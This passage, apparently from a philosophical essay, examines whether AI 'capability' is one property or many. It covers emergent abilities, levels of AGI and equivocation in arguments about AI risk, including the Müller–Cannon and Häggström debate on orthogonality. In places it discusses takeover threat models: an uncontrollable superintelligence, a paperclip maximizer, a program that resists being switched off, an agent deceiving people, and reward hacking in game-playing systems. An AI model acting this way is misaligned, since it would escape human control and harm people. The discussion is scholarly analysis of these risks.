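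The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is untrue. A mistake in carrying a digit, for example, can spoil the next digit too. The calculation also takes the rise in accuracy per token as given and doesn't explain it. It doesn't show that the jump is unimportant, either. A bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number doesn't reach the right person, so for the customer a perfect answer may be the only useful one. Finally, the calculation doesn't rule out that some abilities jump even when researchers measure them on a continuous scale.

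### Jumps that remain

Some differences of degree do become differences of kind. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied small language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. For each size, they had ten models with different random starting points, along with copies of each model that its developers had saved during training. In one task, the model was given a sequence of numbers, then the same sequence without its last number, and had to supply the missing number.

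The answer was a single token, so errors couldn't compound as they do over a long answer. Baherwani and colleagues also measured the probability the model gave the right token, a continuous quantity. It stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. At the two largest sizes, all ten models learned the task, but some smaller models never did.

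The jump came when certain *attention heads*, the parts of a network that select which earlier tokens to use, stopped spreading their attention evenly and began to pick out the relevant tokens. Baherwani and colleagues took the patterns from 16 heads after the jump and imposed them on the copy from just before it, which recovered most of the missing performance. So the change was inside the model and not only in the scoring. But the later copies were 1,000 training steps apart, so a very steep climb between two of them would look the same as a jump.

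This resembles water freezing more than a radical difference in kind, since the same heads were present before and after. Larger models learned the patterns earlier on average, but size didn't fully determine the result. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that models of one size, trained from different random starting points, tended to fall into two groups, one that did well and one that did badly. If researchers train only one model at each size, as they usually must when models are expensive, chance can make the same ability seem to arrive suddenly or gradually. Each model may either have or lack an ability, with larger models more likely to have it. The difference is then one of degree between sizes and one of kind between individual models.

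An ability that appears suddenly can still be predictable, though Wei and colleagues' definition ties suddenness to unpredictability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports that a change inside a network can be used to forecast when it will develop induction heads, attention heads that help it continue a repeated pattern. That forecast covers only one mechanism, whereas a company would want to forecast an ability such as breaking into computers. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes work by Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear once a model's overall error in predicting text falls to a certain level, and that this threshold remains when the abilities are scored continuously.

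The word "emergent" has caused confusion. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some researchers use it for sudden jumps in ability and others for abilities that nobody trained a model to have. Abilities can appear suddenly or gradually whether or not a model was trained to have them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, concludes that the choice of scoring explains some of the jumps but not all. It is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a change in mechanism.

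### A jump to universality, or a table of levels?

The physicist David Deutsch thinks that general intelligence is all or nothing. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes how some systems make a "jump to universality". A script with one picture for each word needs a new picture for every new word, and adding the five-thousandth brings it hardly any closer to covering the language. An alphabet covers every word at once, including words not yet invented. Deutsch believes that people have made a similar jump and can, in principle, explain anything that can be explained. On his view, improving narrow systems one task at a time wouldn't give a machine this power.

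*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) takes a more gradual view. It classifies systems by performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and by generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. According to the summary of the upper levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a general system is "Competent" if it matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, "Expert" if it matches the 90th, "Virtuoso" if it matches the 99th and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everybody. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a "Virtuoso" narrow system. General systems of about 2024 reached only the lowest level, "Emerging".

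In Morris and colleagues' table, "expert" sets the same standard for narrow and general systems, and only the range of tasks differs. This fits the view that "capable" means the same thing for both. But the table doesn't rank a virtuoso at one task against a beginner at many, and it grades generality less finely than performance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the binary division into narrow and general, and proposed five levels of generality instead.

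Deutsch and Morris and colleagues disagree less than they seem to, because Deutsch's universality concerns what a system could do with enough time, memory and knowledge, while Morris and colleagues' levels concern what it can do now. A newborn baby is at the bottom of their table, but Deutsch would say that she already has the capacity to understand physics one day. An old laptop and a data centre can in principle run the same programs, but the data centre is enormously faster. Systems that had made the jump to universality could therefore still differ greatly in degree.

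Evidence for Deutsch's claim is hard to find. A system that does ten thousand different tasks might fail at the next one, and a system that fails might only lack time or memory. The history of writing is also less tidy than the example suggests, since for thousands of years Egyptian scribes mixed signs for words with signs for sounds.

Language models can accept any task that can be written down, whereas a chess engine accepts only chess positions. This may be a difference of kind, but accepting a task doesn't mean being able to complete it, and the rate at which agents succeed still varies by degree.

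### Between one kind and many

The argument so far has assumed that "capable" stands either for one property or for several. In *A Return to the Analogy of Being* (2010), Kris McDaniel describes something in between. He relies on the idea that some properties are more *natural* than others, which roughly means that the things that have them really resemble one another. Being made of copper is quite natural, but being made of copper or born on a Tuesday is not, because it just joins two unrelated properties with "or".

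McDaniel calls a property *analogous* if it is less natural than its specific forms but more natural than an arbitrary disjunction. His main example is existence. If numbers and tables exist in different ways, each way of existing is more unified than existence in general, but existence in general is still more unified than an arbitrary list.

Skill at chess is fairly unified, since a system that plays well in one position will probably play well in the next. General capability might be less unified, because skill at chess does little to predict skill at designing molecules. But it isn't an arbitrary list of skills either, since many kinds of systems improve with more training and more time to work on a problem.

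This account concerns properties, so it is compatible with "capable" having one meaning. It also doesn't require a primary case like the dog's health in Aquinas's example. A critic can object that the account includes too much, since "animal" is the standard example of a univocal word and also seems less unified than "dog" and more unified than a list. A defender could answer that some general properties are as natural as their specific forms. Having mass seems no less natural than having a mass of exactly five kilograms. But then we need a way to measure naturalness, and there is no agreed one.

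For AI, a rough substitute is how well one ability predicts another. Researchers could train many models of the same size from different random starting points and check whether those that learn one skill also tend to learn the rest. If models always learned the skills together, capability would look like a single property. If they learned each skill independently, capability would look more like a list. If only some of the skills tended to appear together, McDaniel's description would fit best.

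## Arguments that fail if the word changes its meaning

Whether capability is one property or several affects what we can prove with the word "capable", because people use words like it to link a claim about one system to a claim about another. An argument commits the fallacy of equivocation if it needs a word to keep one meaning and the word has two. The Latin word *canis* ("dog") named a barking animal, a sea creature and a constellation, which makes this argument possible:

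1. Every dog barks.
2. A certain constellation is a dog.
3. So a certain constellation barks.

Each premise is true in one sense of "dog". But "dog" means an animal in the first premise and a group of stars in the second, so the premises share no middle term.

### Can an analogical word link two premises?

Aristotle held that scientific proof needs a middle term free of equivocation, so medieval philosophers had to decide whether analogical words qualify. "Healthy" can fail as badly as "dog":

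1. Whatever is healthy is alive.
2. Porridge is healthy.
3. So porridge is alive.

Scotus defined a univocal concept partly by its ability to serve as a middle term, and concluded that a proof needs a univocal middle term. Cajetan thought that proportional likeness was enough and, as Hochschild explains, accused Scotus of a logical error. Even if every univocal word expresses something common to the things it covers, it doesn't follow that any word that does this is univocal.

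A favourite medieval example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Aristotle, compares the "bone" of a cuttlefish, the spine of a fish and an ordinary bone. Suppose we call all three bones because each supports its animal's softer parts. We can then safely infer from "Every bone supports softer parts" that a cuttlefish's bone does. The same inference fails for "Every bone owes its hardness to calcium phosphate", because that is true of cows but false of cuttlefish, whose bones are mostly calcium carbonate.

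So Cajetan's answer works only if the things have the property in the conclusion because of a relation they share, and not because of anything peculiar to one of them. The relation must also really be the same on both sides, and Hochschild thinks Cajetan's whole reply depends on this. A follower of Scotus will call that relation a univocal concept, but whoever is right, anyone checking an argument has to find the shared relation and see whether the conclusion follows from it.

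A premise about what is "capable" can cover both a chess engine and an office agent if it relies only on what the two have in common. "Whatever is capable at its task does it better than a beginner" meets this condition, but "whatever is capable at its task can explain how it did it" fails because the engine and the agent don't share the ability to explain.

### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

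Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accuse a well-known argument of equivocation. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, and they set the argument out like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

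The second premise is a short form of the *orthogonality thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2012. His best-known example is a machine that has only one goal, making paperclips, and turns everything, including people, into them.

According to Müller and Cannon, premise 1 is about *general* intelligence, the kind people have. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. Premise 2 is about *instrumental* intelligence, skill at finding the means to a given end. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true when read this way, but then the two premises have no term in common.

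A defender could answer that general intelligence includes the instrumental kind. Müller and Cannon reply that premise 2 would still hold only for the instrumental part. Shelving books takes strength, and a person with any degree of strength could be unable to read, but it doesn't follow that a good librarian could be unable to read.

In "Existential risk from AI and orthogonality" (2021), Müller and Cannon try to repair the standard argument that AI is an existential risk by giving "intelligence" one meaning throughout. If it means general intelligence, they doubt the premise that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, so a person brought up to count grains of sand could decide that this was a poor way to spend a life. A machine that outdoes people at nearly everything should be able to do the same.

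If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt premise 1. AlphaGo finds better Go moves than any human, but it is no threat to anyone, because it can't consider anything beyond the board. Müller and Cannon call this limit its *frame*. To become a threat, a Go program would have to realise, for example, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. A machine that can widen its frame like the general has more than instrumental intelligence. They ask why such a machine would stop before realising that some things matter more than winning at Go.

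They also consider two extra assumptions that might save the argument. The first is that no goal is really better than another, so reflecting on goals is impossible. They object that people who warn of existential risk neither state nor defend this assumption. The second is that a machine might see what is right but have no motive to do it, which they think would also need defending. They still think a merely instrumental system could do enormous damage if people designed or used it badly.

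### Häggström's reply

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He takes up four ways, listed by Müller and Cannon, in which a superintelligent machine might fail to correct a bad goal:

- *It can't reflect on its goals.* Häggström rejects this, since a superintelligence can by definition do what people can.
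- *It can reflect but doesn't.* He thinks it sometimes would, though nobody knows how often.
- *It reflects but keeps its goals.* He accepts this, apart from rare exceptions.
- *It revises its goals but doesn't act on the new ones.* He rejects this, because a machine's goals are by definition what it acts to achieve.

His reply depends mainly on the third answer. Suppose the paperclip machine evaluates whether to protect ecosystems instead. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. Switching would nearly always mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch.

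Häggström's exception is a paperclip-maximizing machine captured by a stronger machine. The captor threatens to destroy it and every paperclip in reach unless it adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and promises to build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The machine gives in because doing so results in more paperclips. Even here, all of its reasoning about goals serves its original goal, so Häggström sees no need for a second kind of intelligence.

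Häggström then discusses thoughts that Müller and Cannon say a Go program can't have, such as "Killing all humans has negative utility". If "can't have" means that the program can't consider the thought, they are wrong, since a superintelligence can consider anything we can. If it means that the program can't come to believe the thought, the reason may be that the thought is false, just as greater intelligence makes it harder to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. For a program that cares only about Go, Häggström says, "negative utility" means fewer games won, and killing everyone need not reduce the number of games it wins.

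This reply gives "utility" a meaning that depends on who is using the word, which Müller and Cannon would probably not accept. Häggström therefore tries a meaning that is the same for everyone, where "negative utility" is more suffering or less pleasure in the world. The program can then conclude that killing everyone has negative utility, but this gives it no reason to avoid it.

Häggström admits that most of his reasoning would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and whoever knew them had to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He also admits to some circularity, because he assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal, which is part of what is in dispute.

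He doubts that the Tall Order is true, but argues that uncertainty about it lowers the risk of catastrophe without removing it. To illustrate with invented figures, if the Tall Order has a 30% chance of being true, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% if it is false, the overall chance of catastrophe is at least 0.7 × 0.1, or 7%. It could be higher, because the true morality might favour replacing us with happier beings.

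### Which steps survive

Müller and Cannon later discussed their paper with critics in an online thread, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, and offered a more formal version of the argument:

1. If there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent system that is out of human control and can have any goals, then AI poses an existential risk.
2. There is such a prospect.
3. So AI poses an existential risk.

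This version is valid because both premises describe the same system. Their objection is no longer a charge of equivocation, but it still raises a serious doubt about whether the second premise is true. It questions whether a system could be flexible enough to escape our control and still never rethink its goal.

Häggström partly answers Müller and Cannon's argument with his account of how a machine would judge its own goals. Müller and Cannon show that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, but their argument also requires that reflection would lead it to better ones. A commentator in the thread pointed out that an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist could both become more intelligent without either changing sides. Another warned that a machine able to change its goals might replace a harmless goal with a harmful one.

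Dung's later reply, *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, separates moral reasoning from moral motivation. A machine could write the best ethics papers in the world without caring about their conclusions. Dung also answers the point that people revise their goals by arguing that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. Hunger strikers complicate this, since they overrule the drive for food, though they presumably still feel it.

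Dung thinks that Häggström conceded too much. *Moral internalism* is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right has some motive to do it. According to Dung, this is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, so it doesn't guarantee that a machine that knew the moral truth would be motivated by it. If a machine says "Killing is wrong" and then kills everyone, an internalist will say that it never made a genuine moral judgement, but this doesn't prevent the killing. The Tall Order needs an argument that intelligence itself produces the motive.

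Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes a different argument against the orthogonality thesis. An agent in the real world faces too many possibilities to examine them all, so it needs some way to tell what is relevant. Heylighen argues that language models get this from human writing, absorbing human values along with human knowledge, and that the orthogonality thesis therefore doesn't apply to them. This is a good reason to doubt that a language model would fill the world with paperclips because it misunderstood a request, but a weaker reason to expect it to behave well. An agent can know what matters to people and use that knowledge to deceive them, as con artists do.

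The word "can" in premise 2 is also ambiguous. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* distinguishes the claim that nearly all pairings of high intelligence and motivation are possible from the claim that they are all about equally likely. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström draw a related distinction in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020). The strong thesis is that nearly any goal is compatible with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment, while the weak thesis is only that each pairing is possible in some environment. The captured paperclip machine is a counterexample to the strong thesis but not to the weak one.

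The weaker claims are easier to defend, but they show only that a dangerous machine is possible. Anyone who uses them to argue that the danger is large has changed the meaning of "can" between the premise and the conclusion. This is a clearer case of equivocation than the one Müller and Cannon found in "intelligence".

### One licence for the generator and the agent?

Suppose a legislator argues as follows:

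1. Dangerous systems need a licence before release.
2. A molecule generator is dangerous.
3. An autonomous agent is dangerous.
4. So both need the same licence.

A generator that may propose a poison and an agent that may itself do harm can still be dangerous in the same sense. Whether both need a licence depends on what "dangerous" means in the licensing rule.

| Meaning of "dangerous" in the rule | Does the rule cover the generator? | Does it cover the agent? |
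|---|---|---|
| Could contribute to serious harm | Yes | Yes |
| Can design highly toxic substances | Yes | Only if it has that ability |
| May take harmful actions that nobody asked for | No | Yes |
| Is likely to lead to serious harm once released | Depends on its users and safeguards | Depends on its access and safeguards |

If "dangerous" has the first meaning in all three premises, it follows that both systems need a licence. If it has the second or third meaning throughout, the rule may cover only one of them, and the legislator can extend it to the other only by changing the word's meaning partway through the argument. The fourth meaning can lead to a mistake unrelated to generality. A generator that could design a nerve agent is hazardous, but if its maker will release it only to a few vetted laboratories, it may not be likely to lead to harm. Someone who shows that it is hazardous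 and then applies a rule about likely harm has changed the meaning of "dangerous", even though the argument concerns only one narrow system.

Even with the first meaning, it doesn't follow that the systems need "the same licence". "Every dangerous system needs a licence" can mean that each needs some licence or other, or that they all need the same one. Lorry drivers and pilots both need a licence, but a lorry licence doesn't permit its holder to fly an aeroplane. The legislator's conclusion follows only if the first premise means that one licence covers every dangerous system.

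A legislator might have good reasons to adopt such a rule, for example to have a single office enforce it. One meaning of "dangerous" can justify one law for both systems, but the examiners would still have to ask different questions about each. For the generator, they would want to know who can use it and whether it will design known poisons. For the agent, they would want to know what it can access and who can stop it.

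### From safe narrow systems to safe general ones

A third argument starts from experience:

1. Chess engines have played for decades without seriously injuring anyone.
2. Chess engines and general-purpose agents are both AI systems.
3. So general-purpose agents are probably safe.

"Safe" can mean "unlikely to cause serious harm" throughout this argument, so the argument doesn't have to rely on a change in meaning. It is still a bad argument because the evidence is weak.

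A perfect record supports a conclusion about further cases of the same kind. If *n* independent trials produce no accidents, we can be 95% confident that the chance of an accident in each trial is below about 3/*n*. Three million chess games without an accident would put that bound at about one in a million per game. But the calculation assumes that the next trial is like the earlier ones, so we can't use the chess record to estimate the risk from an agent with access to a company's email.

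The engine's safety record is so good because its only output is a move, and a bad move can only lose someone a game. An agent that can send messages and run programs lacks this protection, so the engine's record is almost no evidence of how safe the agent is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Scotus, Cajetan and Geoffrey of Aspall, a thirteenth-century commentator on Aristotle, never suggested using analogies to support merely probable conclusions. People now do this routinely, for example when they test a drug on mice before giving it to patients. Such an argument works only if the drug acts through much the same causes in mice and people, though the two can differ in other ways.

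Some evidence from narrow AI meets this requirement. Dung points out that systems trained to play video games often find ways to earn points without playing properly, such as moving in circles forever. Developers train these systems by reinforcement learning, which rewards them according to a score, and use forms of the same method on general models. So these exploits are some evidence that general systems may also learn to score well without doing what the score is meant to reward.

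Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues from the limits of one narrow task, prediction, that we need not fear a machine rapidly making itself more intelligent by rewriting its own program. Benthall's reasoning is that the machine would have to become better at prediction, and that a program can do little about this by itself. Its calculations can't improve once they are perfectly accurate, its hardware limits its speed, and it can't improve its starting assumptions without learning from data. Further progress needs better hardware or more data from outside.

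"Prediction" has the same meaning for a weather model and a general agent, so Benthall's argument doesn't equivocate. Its weak point is factual. A general agent might be able to buy hardware and collect data, and Benthall leaves open how hard that would be. He doesn't claim his argument is decisive.

We can tell the two kinds of failure apart by replacing the word with its definition wherever it occurs. Suppose a company argues that its chatbot is safe because it refuses harmful requests, and that an agent built on the same model will therefore be safe too. With the definitions written out, the premise is that the chatbot refuses harmful requests, and the conclusion is that the agent is unlikely to cause serious harm. These are different claims, which is hard to see when both use the word "safe". In the argument about chess engines, the definition stays the same throughout, and the problem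 is that the sample is of the wrong kind. Observing agents would improve that sample, but observing more refusals would not make the two meanings of "safe" the same.

### Banning the word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers extends this kind of replacement to disagreements between people. He bans the disputed word and asks both sides to restate their disagreement without it. If they still disagree about something in the original dispute, the dispute is not merely verbal; otherwise, they were probably arguing about the word.

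A puzzle from William James illustrates this. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? The dispute disappears if we describe what happens without the words "go round", because everyone agrees that the man is first north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, and that he never gets from its belly to its back.

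Müller and Cannon's dispute with Häggström doesn't disappear so easily. If we ban "intelligence", along with "superintelligent", both sides can discuss these two claims:

- People could build a machine that plans, persuades and invents so much better than they do that they could not control it.
- Such a machine could think about its original goal and still pursue it, even if this led to human extinction.

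Müller and Cannon are willing to grant the first claim but doubt the second, which Häggström accepts unless the Tall Order is true. They therefore disagree about how a certain kind of machine would behave, and agreeing on a definition of "intelligence" would not settle that.

A second ban, on the word "better", is harder to obey. Müller and Cannon think a reflective machine would see that some goals are better than others. Häggström can say "leads to more paperclips" or "reduces suffering" instead, but Müller and Cannon may insist that neither phrase captures what they mean. Chalmers allows that some concepts, possibly including the moral "ought", may be too basic to restate in other terms. If "better" is one of them, banning it can't show whether that part of the dispute is verbal.

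The claim about behaviour doesn't contain the word "better", though, so researchers can begin to test it. They could train models of increasing capability to pursue the same odd goal, give each a chance to reconsider it, and record how often they abandon it. It would be some evidence for Müller and Cannon if the more capable models gave up the goal more often, without any training that favoured doing so, and some evidence for Häggström if capability made no difference. Researchers would still have to extend either result to machines far more capable than the ones they tested.
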